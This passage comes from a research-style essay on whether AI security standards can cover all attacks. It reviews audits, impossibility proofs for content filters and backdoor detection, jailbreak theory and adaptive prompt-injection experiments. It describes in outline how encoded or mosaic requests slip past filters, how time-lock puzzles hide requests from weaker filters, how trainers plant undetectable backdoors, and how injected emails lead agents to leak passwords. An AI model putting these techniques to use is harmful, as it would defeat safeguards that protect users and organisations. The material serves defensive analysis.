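*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) used a different method to audit three documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI toolkit of the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, a European Commission checklist for trustworthy AI. It found 136 "security concerns", and its abstract states that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. Of the coverage figures, this percentage is the most likely to mislead.

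Five researchers read the documents line by line, looking for any recommendation or policy that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. The 136 concerns they recorded are therefore faulty provisions, not threats, and the figure of about 69% for NIST isn't the share of threats left out of its framework. For example, the ICO's toolkit suggests that organisations map how data flows through their systems but doesn't require it, and NIST's framework uses "acceptable limits" without defining it. The researchers then rated each concern for probability and severity.

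Madhavan and colleagues also use "unaddressed" in a special sense, to mean the share of a document's concerns that are rated high or extremely high. This measures how serious the flaws are on average, but it doesn't measure how much the document leaves out. A document with 100 flaws, 10 of them serious, would score 10%, while a document with a single serious flaw would score 100%, though most people would rather rely on the second.

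The figures published in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* are also inconsistent. The text lists 78 concerns for NIST's framework, 19 of them extremely high and 30 high, which makes 49 of 78, or 63%. The results give 69.23%, which would require 54 serious concerns, and the discussion gives 56.41%, which would require 44. For the ICO toolkit and ALTAI, the counts give 63% and 61%, but the published figures are 80% and 75%. One table also swaps the rows for NIST and ALTAI. The July 2025 revision still has 69.23% in its abstract.

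The researchers read the provisions carefully and agreed closely on which ones were concerns (Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, ranged from 0.84 to 0.90). Four industry experts checked only a sample of these concerns, chosen to favour the serious ones, and rejected some. The researchers acknowledge that their method did not account for concerns they missed.

Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three documents was written as a security standard. The ICO toolkit and ALTAI exist to protect people's rights and encourage trustworthy AI, and security is a side issue in them. Several of the study's examples involve no attacker, such as the algorithm that predicted British students' grades in 2020 and the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car. Madhavan and colleagues audited the documents because many organisations use them as security guides anyway, assuming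 that compliance will keep them safe. The study is persuasive that this assumption is wrong. A company that followed only the ICO toolkit would have a poor defence against the malicious email in the previous section.

The two audits overlap on NIST's Risk Management Framework. Nguyen and colleagues found that it covers 48.7% of threats, while Madhavan and colleagues found that it leaves 69.23% of risks unaddressed, which sounds like about 31% coverage. The two figures can't meaningfully be averaged, and the second doesn't confirm the first, because the first is a share of invented multi-agent threats and the second is the share of one document's drafting flaws that the researchers rated serious.

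### Checking lists against recorded cases

Auditors can also test a list by trying to fit real cases into it. In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) compared 52 case studies from MITRE ATLAS with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. They found "substantial but uneven alignment", with three kinds of gap. Some OWASP categories rarely appear in the ATLAS cases, some weaknesses are specific to one type of input or system, and OWASP's list does not capture how attackers prepare before they touch the target.

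These gaps are roughly what one would expect from the purposes of the two documents. OWASP ranks weaknesses in applications, which do not include an attacker's week of research on a company. One strength of the comparison is that it checks each catalogue against the other, since an audit that treats one as the reference can find faults only in the other. Still, MITRE chose which 52 cases to write up, so they are not a random sample of attacks, and even catalogues that agree perfectly can both miss the same threat.

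Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, presents a taxonomy with nine domains and 53 sub-threats (52 in one passage). He reports that all 133 incidents he tested from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, fitted into it. He describes the taxonomy as a "definitive" audit checklist for completeness.

A perfect score is much easier to get with broad categories. A taxonomy with only one category would classify every incident, but it would not help an auditor. Of the 133 incidents, 81 went into "misuse", which includes prompt injection, deepfakes, disinformation and employees using unapproved AI tools. Another 36 went into "unreliable outputs", so two domains accounted for 88% of the cases.

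Huwyler's test was also not quite independent, because he had already used the AI Incident Database, among other sources, to decide which sub-threats to prioritise. It also covered more than attacks. He defines unreliable outputs as errors that happen without outside manipulation, so at least 27% of the incidents had no attacker. Including them suits his purpose of helping companies estimate financial losses of every kind, and giving lawyers and engineers a shared vocabulary has some value. But an auditor who checked off all 53 sub-threats would establish only that the organisation had considered them, and 133 incidents from less than six months of public reports can't show whether the list is complete.

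A threat can also be on every list without anyone having tested a defence against it. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of agent security from 2022 to 2026 and looked more closely at 22 that had attacked real agents and published their code, prompts or data. These 22 concentrate on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly against single agents. Attacks that unfold over a long time, or that exploit human users or complex groups of agents, have received less attention. Baek and colleagues caution that this describes the studies they selected, since they left work without public materials out of the 22.

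Their finding raises a problem for the 193 threats of Nguyen and colleagues, which are by design threats to groups of agents, one of the areas with the least experimental evidence. A framework can score a 3 on such a threat by recommending a specific mitigation that nobody has tested against a determined attacker.

### Estimating the chance of something new

All these audits use lists of threats people have already thought of. Statisticians can estimate, from past observations alone, how likely the next one is to be of a kind not yet seen. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s while working on German Enigma ciphers. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) gives the Good–Turing estimate as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

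Suppose a database holds 100 incidents, and 12 of them used a technique that appears in no other incident. The estimated chance that the next incident will use a technique not in the database is then 12/100, or 12%.

Any of the 100 incidents could have arrived last. The last incident's technique would have been new only if no other incident used it, and exactly 12 incidents meet that condition. So the last incident would have used a new technique in 12 of the 100 cases.

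Algebra gives the same result. If a technique has probability *p* of appearing in any one incident, the chance that it appears exactly once among *n* incidents is *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Adding this up over all techniques and dividing by *n* gives the estimate's average value, the sum of *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is also the probability that incident number *n* uses a technique absent from the previous *n* − 1. On average, the estimate is therefore exactly right for the last incident and too high for the next one by at most 1/*n*, or one percentage point with 100 incidents.

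Individual estimates are much noisier than that. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error of Good–Turing with a sample of size *n* is between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n*. With 100 incidents, the typical error is up to about 8 percentage points, so a 12% estimate is compatible with a true figure of 5% or 20%. With 1,000 incidents, it is at most about 2.5 points.

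Biologists use the same idea to decide how many more genomes to sequence, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) explains. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts it to machine learning systems by including conditions that have occurred too rarely for the system to handle reliably, as well as those that have never occurred. A similar adjustment would suit security, where one recorded case is often not enough to design a control.

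The estimate depends on how finely the database divides techniques, as audit scores do. In Huwyler's data, three of the nine domains account for 124 of the 133 incidents. The other nine incidents are spread over six domains, so at most five domains can contain exactly one incident, and the estimated chance of an incident from a new domain is below 4%. If the same incidents were sorted by the exact wording of the prompt or the exact software flaw, nearly all would be unique, and the estimate would approach 100%. Both estimates are valid, but they measure different kinds of novelty. A security team would care mainly about something in between, such as a technique that existing controls would miss.

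A more serious difficulty is that Good–Turing assumes observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Attackers, unlike genetic variants, can read ATLAS and adapt to it. If defenders block the recorded techniques, attackers have a reason to look for unrecorded ones, so a good catalogue makes a novel attack more likely.

If a quarter of attackers deliberately look for something new and always find it, while the rest behave as they did before, the chance that the next attack is new is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.12, or 34%. That is nearly three times the 12% estimate. Imitation lowers the share of new attacks. Once someone publishes a working technique, many attackers copy it, so a technique that was new this month may make up half of next month's incidents.

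Most attackers probably reuse techniques that work, like the people who held up masks and photographs to ID.me's cameras, and for them the assumption may be tolerable. The recorded incidents also leave out attacks that victims never noticed, and new techniques are presumably harder to notice than old ones, so 12% is better read as a rough floor for skilled attackers than as a forecast. It is still more informative than a claim of 100% classification because it estimates the unknown part, and a database keeper who calculated it every quarter could see whether the catalogue was catching up.

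### From a mention to a stopped attack

Coverage scores mostly measure whether a document mentions an attack and perhaps offers a control. Estimating protection requires multiplying the score by the other two measures, effect and reach.

Each share has to be a share of what the previous step left over. Suppose that a standard names the techniques used in 90% of attacks. It requires a control for 80% of the attacks it names, and the control stops half of the attacks to which it applies. Finally, 60% of attacks are aimed at systems whose owners follow the standard. The standard then stops

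0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216,

or about 22% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, 900 use a named technique, 720 of those face a required control on paper, the control would stop 360, and 216 of the 360 hit an organisation that has actually put it in place.

The earlier invented standard had 90% coverage by name, 60% by control and 40% in effect. Each figure is a share of the same ten attacks, so multiplying them directly would count the same omission several times. Converted to conditional shares, they become 9/10, 6/9 and 4/6, and multiplying these by a reach of one half gives the same 20% as before.

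Comparing the factors shows which improvement would help most. In the new example, naming every attack in the standard would raise the total from 21.6% to 24%. Getting every organisation to follow the standard as it is would raise it to 36%, and controls that always worked would double it to 43.2%. A publisher with a long list and weak controls therefore gains little by adding threats, though new editions of a catalogue tend to attract attention for their additions.

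Two of the simplifications in this sum pull in opposite directions. It assumes that a standard does nothing against attacks that it doesn't name, which is too pessimistic if some of its controls are general, such as a rule that a person must approve outgoing mail. If general controls stopped 30% of the unnamed attacks on organisations that follow the standard, they would add 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 1.8 percentage points. The sum also counts reach in attacks, and attackers prefer easy targets. If the 60% of systems that follow the standard drew only 30% of the attacks, the result would fall from 21.6% to 10.8%. (Their owners might be perfectly happy with this, since part of the benefit of following a standard is that the attacker goes elsewhere.)

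Published audits supply evidence for at most the first two factors, naming and controls, and the choice of threshold can affect the resulting estimate more than anything else. If we use OWASP's score from Nguyen and colleagues as the combined share for those two factors, and keep the invented 0.5 and 0.6 for the rest, the list would stop about 20% of attacks with the 65.3% figure and about 4% with the 14.5% figure. The closest thing to a measurement of reach is the World Economic Forum survey on checking AI tools before deployment, but it does not show which standard, if any, the organisations were following.

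## Whether a list of attacks can ever be complete

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next incident will use a new technique, but it can't show whether a catalogue of attacks could ever be complete. Several researchers have tried to answer that question with proofs. Their results are sound, but each depends on particular assumptions, and they are easily mistaken for the much larger claim that no standard could cover every attack.

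### Why no program detects every virus

The oldest of these proofs concerns computer viruses. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, imagines a perfect detector, which correctly identifies whether any program will infect others. A virus writer could put a copy of the detector inside a new program that runs it on its own code, then does the opposite of what the detector predicts. If the detector labels the program a virus, the program does nothing, so it isn't a virus. If the detector labels it harmless, the program infects others. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist.

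Cohen wrote a detector that caught one sample virus by looking for 1234567 in the first line of a file, then pointed out that an attacker could defeat it by changing the line to 123456. No detector catches every virus, even though each virus can be caught by some detector. The same is true of lists of specific attack patterns. Anyone can add an attack once it is known, but an attacker who has read the list can write a variant that isn't on it.

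He also described a virus that inserts random, useless statements into each copy of itself. A list of its forms would never end, though the single entry "virus" would cover them all. The proof shows that no automatic test can always tell correctly whether a program belongs under that entry.

Evans reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. For any program P, Evans builds a new program that runs P and then infects a file. P's own file changes are redirected to a temporary copy, in case P is already a virus, so the new program is a virus only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

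Evans adds that the strict result does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A program on such a machine must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a detector could wait to see which happens. But a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has 2^1000 possible states, a number with 302 digits, so the wait could be too long to be practical.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, adapt the argument to AI agents. Their example agent has a computer run some program and, if that program finishes, run a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is dangerous then means predicting whether the first program finishes. If the agent's context and running time are limited, a checker can decide this, but the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve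 with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving it.

The agent in this proof is designed to be unpredictable, and an agent with three simple tools might be easy to check. Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, which may matter more to people who certify products. For example, suppose one agent can read a mailbox but not send anything, and another can send mail but not read the mailbox. If they share a folder, the pair can leak passwords, even though an assessor who examined each alone might have passed both.

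### Filtering by meaning

Many AI products pass the model's output through a filter that looks for harmful content. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that such a filter cannot be complete if it judges text by its meaning. They begin with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. To block malware written by a model, a filter has to answer such a question. As with viruses, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to outputs of limited length.

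Their next argument does apply to short outputs. A user asks the model to encode its answer with a cipher the user can reverse. Any permitted text could be the encoded form of a forbidden one under some cipher. If a filter must block everything the user might decode into something forbidden, it has to block every output or none.

This needs a model that can follow the encoding instructions accurately and a filter that sees only the output. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result no longer holds if the filter also sees the prompt. In practice, a cautious filter could also block text encoded with a simple cipher because it looks like gibberish.

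These objections don't apply to a simpler attack. In three separate conversations, a user asks for an email inviting someone to download an attachment, a function that records keystrokes in a file, and a function that emails a file. Each request is harmless on its own, but together the answers make a program for stealing passwords. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt, and they conclude that filtering is a security problem that better classifiers will not solve. They recommend access control, which limits what content from untrusted sources can affect.

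Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) extended this work in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, which identifies exactly when a perfect filter is possible. If a model can produce any text at all, a filter that blocks everything a policy forbids and passes everything it permits exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a policy against false text or against code that does harm when it runs. For a policy that no algorithm can decide, any filter that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

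A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still have a very low error rate. If it misjudged one text of each length, among texts written in zeros and ones, it would be wrong about only one in roughly 10^30 texts of 100 characters. Amer and colleagues state explicitly that their theorem sets no minimum error rate. But a low average error is less reassuring against attackers than against ordinary users, because attackers look for the mistakes.

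Some errors come from missing information rather than the limits of algorithms. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives the example of an email asking an agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. The email looks the same whether the story is true or invented. If the agent complies with probability *x*, it fails a genuine client with probability 1 − *x* and obeys a fraud with probability *x*. The two error rates add up to 1 for any *x*, so a more intelligent model does no better. A phone call to the client would help, but the theorem does not establish whether a particular agent has a way to check.

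*The Defense Trilemma* (2026), the narrowest of that year's results, covers defences that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. It assumes that the defence gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged. Safe prompts lie arbitrarily close to the border with unsafe ones, so the defence must also leave some prompt on the border unchanged. The result does not cover blocklists, output filters or human review, all of which a company can add.

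### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

Training a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes bad behaviour rare but doesn't eliminate it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a prompt can bring the rare behaviour back. The paper treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, which has a small weight α. Each sentence in the prompt that is typical of the bad component raises this weight, on average multiplying the odds in favour of that component by at least e^β, where β measures how easily the two components can be told apart.

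Suppose that α is e^−20, or about two in a billion, and β is 10. After one such sentence the odds are still about 22,000 to 1 against the bad component. After two they are even, and after three they are 22,000 to 1 in its favour. The general formula for a prompt long enough to bring the model within ε of the bad component's behaviour is

length = (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β sentences.

Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer would lengthen the attack by only about 0.7 of a sentence in this example. Taking the best of *n* answers adds only (ln *n*)/β to its length. A fixed safety prompt helps more, since the attack has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length.

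Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20 for Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Since nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, they used a copy they had trained to behave badly in its place. The chat model's behaviour turned bad after roughly as many sentences as the theory predicted. β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version without safety training. This suggests that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger, though they leave this as a conjecture.

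The theorem doesn't apply if α is exactly zero. It also assumes that the bad component stays bad whatever the prompt, and it covers a model on its own, without filters or limits on prompt length. Still, it matters for any standard that relies on testing before release. Even if a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a million ordinary tests, an attacker may need only a few sentences to make it misbehave.

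### Messages that a weaker filter cannot read

Filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect and use much less computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) exploit this difference in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* by using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

A toy puzzle uses the primes 7 and 11, whose product is 77. The solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and anyone who knows the two primes can subtract multiples of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 from that exponent, which leaves 2^4, or 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a huge number of squarings, the puzzle's maker still gets the answer almost at once, but everyone else has to do the squarings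 in order.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request using the answer to a puzzle that the target model has time to solve but a much faster filter does not. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A text generator needs random bits to choose its words, so the attacker uses these bits to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The target model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. Without solving the puzzle, the filter cannot distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

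Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists, not that any model on the market behaves this way, and they concede that their example is contrived. The theorem doesn't cover filters that are as powerful as the model or have access to its internals. They also prove a version for output filters that holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model, but it relies on a definition of harm they constructed for the purpose. In their defence, they point out that a flaw in Ethereum contracts also looked contrived until 2016, when a thief used it to take more than $60 million.

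### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A company that buys a trained model may want to check it for backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm adds a hidden check for a digital signature placed in tiny details of the form, such as the last digits of the amount requested. Whoever holds the secret key can get any application approved. Without the key, no one can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and an unaltered one differ.

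That guarantee applies to customers who can only query the model. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues hide the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with its starting random numbers. They haven't shown this for large language models.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient method can reveal these backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues make a stronger claim in NIST's taxonomy, calling them information-theoretically undetectable, which would mean that no amount of computing could reveal them.

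This is a good reason for a standard not to rely on inspecting the finished model. A standard could instead require the customer to supply the random numbers, or the trainer to prove that the training ran as agreed. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss both remedies. They warn that proving the training takes much more work than doing it, and that the approach works only for customers who need computing power but not the trainer's expertise.

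### The assumptions behind the proofs

The results of Cohen, Evans, Glukhov and colleagues, and Amer and colleagues don't depend on any unproved assumption about how hard a computation is. Wolf and colleagues rely on assumptions about the structure of language models. The results on hidden prompts and backdoors, however, would fail if certain computations turned out to be easy.

| Result | What must be hard |
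|---|---|
| Hidden prompts, filter weaker than the model | Solving time-lock puzzles quickly |
| Hidden prompts, model and attacker share a secret | Reversing one-way functions |
| Hidden prompts, model has a public key | Breaking public-key encryption |
| Backdoors hidden from people who query the model | Forging digital signatures |
| Backdoors hidden from people who inspect a random Fourier feature model | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) |
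| Backdoors hidden from people who inspect a network with one hidden layer | Finding a fully connected group planted in a random network |

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents Anthropic's refutation. None of the results in the table assumes this hypothesis. They assume that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution, which is a weaker condition, and the new algorithm isn't polynomial. The claim that a PSPACE-complete problem is intractable is also unaffected, though it too rests on an unproven conjecture.

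The other finding is harder to assess. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. The toy puzzle above is a small version of one based on RSA, a widely used encryption system. Bloomingbit, citing the Financial Times, reports that the findings do not break RSA-2048.

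Anthropic and OpenAI also say that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. These standards depend mainly on lattice problems, and Ball and colleagues note that researchers have built time-lock puzzles from lattices too. So the theorem about weak filters probably stands, even if its original construction has to change.

### From "no perfect detector" to "no complete standard"

A standard can often cover an attack without requiring anyone to recognise it. For example, a company that never lets its email agent send messages has stopped the theft of passwords by email, whether or not anyone can recognise the malicious instruction. So the fact that no algorithm can recognise every attack does not prove that no standard can cover every attack.

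The theorems about filters also concern the demand to both block everything bad and pass everything good. Blocking everything bad is easy if the owner accepts losing some of the good, since a filter can simply block all text. The main question is how much usefulness the owner has to give up, and the proofs don't give a figure.

They do rule out some ways of wording a requirement. No filter can exactly meet a requirement that a system never produce harmful content, if harm is defined by meaning. Amer and colleagues recommend instead stating a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of attacker. ETSI's requirement that systems "withstand" attacks would be much easier to assess in that form.

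A standard can also require a property of the system instead of listing attacks. Amer and colleagues prove that if software monitors an agent's actions and can stop each one, it can exactly enforce a ban on any named set of harmful actions. For the email agent, the rule might be that no message goes to an address outside an approved list without a person's consent. The software checks the address against the list before each message goes out.

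This is compatible with Franco and Gershenson's proof, which is about deciding whether a program is dangerous, with danger defined by everything the program computes. The monitor only has to recognise an action when the agent attempts it.

The rule still depends on a list, but the list now covers the ways information can leave the company's own system. An agent that can't send mail might still leak a password by opening a web address that contains it, an attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe. The company would have to ban that route too. Because it chose the agent's tools, it has a reasonable chance of finding every such route, but a much smaller chance of predicting every sentence that might mislead the model.

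*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* similarly defines four required properties: the agent's tools are authentic, data stays where it belongs, privileges have limits, and one tool's content doesn't contaminate another's context. Its combined design reaches a theoretical coverage of 91%, or about 21 of the 23 attack types on its list. That figure doesn't measure protection against attacks missing from the list.

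### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is a guarantee that a classifier's answer will not change if an attacker alters the input by less than a stated amount. One way to get this guarantee is randomised smoothing. The operator adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer.

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the same answer on a share *p* of all possible noisy copies. Changing the input by a distance *r* moves the whole cloud of copies by *r*. The new cloud overlaps the old one, so the share giving that answer can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The answer keeps its majority as long as

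*r* < σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the guarantee holds for any change smaller than 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. It holds however the attacker found the change, so it covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

The operator has to estimate *p* by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that *p* is above 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.62. Each decision takes a thousand runs of the classifier, and the guarantee still has a small chance of being wrong.

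The larger drawback is usually lost accuracy. To certify a radius of 1.0 with *p* still at 0.9, the operator would need σ = 0.78, about three times as much noise. More noise hides more of the detail that the classifier uses, so *p* tends to fall as σ rises. Goldwasser and colleagues, who analyse smoothing as a defence against backdoors, warn that the noise needed to neutralise some backdoors could make the classifier useless even on clean inputs. Vassilev and colleagues also note that systems optimised for robustness may be less accurate and less fair.

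Many attacks fall outside the radius that the guarantee covers. The printed eyeglass frames change a small part of the image a lot, and the masks people held up to ID.me's cameras changed nearly all of it. The guarantee doesn't protect against data extraction. It also fits prompt injection poorly, because adding "forward the passwords" to an email is not a small change in any useful sense.

The guarantee holds within its radius even if the model has a backdoor, because it comes from how the operator runs the classifier, not from who trained it. But a malicious trainer who knows the noise level can design a trigger that exceeds the radius. Certifying a classifier by inspecting it would be weaker still. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer could supply a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a perfectly robust one, even though every input has a nearby version that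 fools it.

### CaMeL and the limits on untrusted data

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to agents. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One language model, the planner, receives the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. Another model, the reader, processes emails and web pages but has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the plan and calls the tools. It labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call to decide whether to allow it.

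Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in some messages and tell him that the meeting is at three. The planner writes a plan to fetch the messages, have the reader extract the address, and send the note. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords, the agent won't forward them, because the reader can't send anything and the plan has no such step. The injected text can only change the value that the reader returns, though this may affect which of the planner's branches the software follows.

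The injected text could still make the reader return the attacker's address as Bob's. A policy that blocks recipients taken from untrusted messages would prevent this, but it would also block Bob's real address, which came from the same messages. The user would then have to confirm the address, or the task would fail.

Other tasks fit the design badly. A request such as "do whatever Anna asks in her email" requires the plan to depend on text that the planner must not see. CaMeL also checks its policies only when the plan reaches each tool call, so a long job can fail at the last step after using a lot of computing. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner receives an example of how the violation could happen and can try again. Their check accounts for every possible number of loop repetitions, so it sometimes rejects safe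 plans.

CaMeL doesn't protect against every attack. It trusts the user, the prompts and the output of some tools, so it doesn't cover a malicious user or a compromised trusted tool. An injected instruction can still make the reader write a misleading summary. The protection also depends on people writing good policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python, such as its error handling, make it hard to establish strong guarantees about information flow.

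A stricter rule, which allows a firmer proof, permanently removes any tool that an injection could misuse as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. The email agent could read a customer's message and draft a reply, but a person would have to send it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses the proof-checking program Isabelle to verify that this rule is sufficient for every plan and every way the model might behave, provided that each injection makes one tool call on a schedule fixed in advance. The proof doesn't cover a model that uses a secret to decide when to obey, a tool whose reply depends on the call, or an untrusted planner.

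### Impossible or only unsolved

Some of the limits on defences that Vassilev and colleagues describe in NIST's taxonomy are proven, while others depend on current knowledge. They cite work by Glukhov, Wolf and their colleagues as evidence of theoretical limits. They also cite a proof that detecting altered inputs is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which is hard but not known to be impossible. They call the design of defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process" because many tasks lack theoretically secure algorithms, though someone could still invent them.

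Formal verification is unsolved in the same sense. Engineers already use mathematical proof to check aviation and cryptographic software, but it is very expensive, so they mostly do so where regulations require it. Vassilev and colleagues think formal verification could provide much-needed guarantees for neural networks if researchers can extend it to today's large models at an acceptable cost.

Testing is still useful despite both kinds of limit. Vassilev and colleagues argue that it can close off many routes of attack and make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in. They also advise organisations in high-stakes settings to consider measures beyond testing.

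No filter can exactly identify harmful meaning in texts of any length. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, weak filters cannot protect every possible model. Protecting a useful email agent from every hidden instruction is an unsolved problem, and it may be impossible if the agent must judge unverifiable claims on its own. A standard can include a provisional control for an unsolved problem and set a date to review it, but a clause that requires something impossible can only be fixed by changing the requirement.

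## Whether the required defences stop the attacks

Nobody has solved prompt injection, so a standard has to rely on provisional defences, and only experiments can show how well they work. Suppose the company with the email agent buys a filter that scans incoming messages for hidden instructions. On a broad reading of ETSI's provision on checking inputs, the company has complied. Whether the filter would stop password theft depends heavily on the attacker.

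Developers often test a defence by replaying a fixed set of known attacks. Real attackers can study the defence and keep changing their message until it works, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. A defence that stops nearly every known attack can still fail against almost all adaptive ones.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

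The team searched for attacks in four ways. It used gradients, which show how small changes to the input alter a model's output. It trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that worked, and it had another model mutate promising attacks over many rounds. It also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the researchers chose whichever method seemed most likely to break it. Here is one example of each kind of defence they tested:

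| Kind of defence | Example | What it does | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Scans text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Secret check | MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and compares its actions | 95% |

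On the benchmark's own fixed attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% against Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

PIGuard performed best of the four filters, and the other three let through more than 90% of the attacks. Many of the successful attack messages read like routine office notes, for example a company rule that the agent must complete an extra step before finishing the user's task. A filter strict enough to catch those would also block many genuine ones.

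The search found attacks that beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how it operates, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. This matters for standards because attackers can learn from a published standard which defences to expect, so a required defence has to hold up even when attackers know how the defence works.

These figures don't estimate the share of real attacks that would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, showed them the filter's confidence score after each try. An outsider emailing a company usually sees much less. The researchers also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They still recommend filters as one layer of defence because they block unsophisticated attackers. None of the twelve defences was a design like CaMeL, which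 restricts what untrusted text can affect.

US government staff had found a similar gap months earlier. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes tests on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters malicious instructions in the data while doing a legitimate task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

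Staff then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks, using a random portion of the office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back, so it did not work only on the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the simulated travel, banking and Slack environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the target company. The model is now old, so the 81% is weak evidence about current models, but the method is still a good way to check whether a defence stops new attacks.

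The largest of the 2025 experiments was a public contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran with the UK institute from 8 March to 6 April. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Automated judges scored the entries, and human experts settled appeals.

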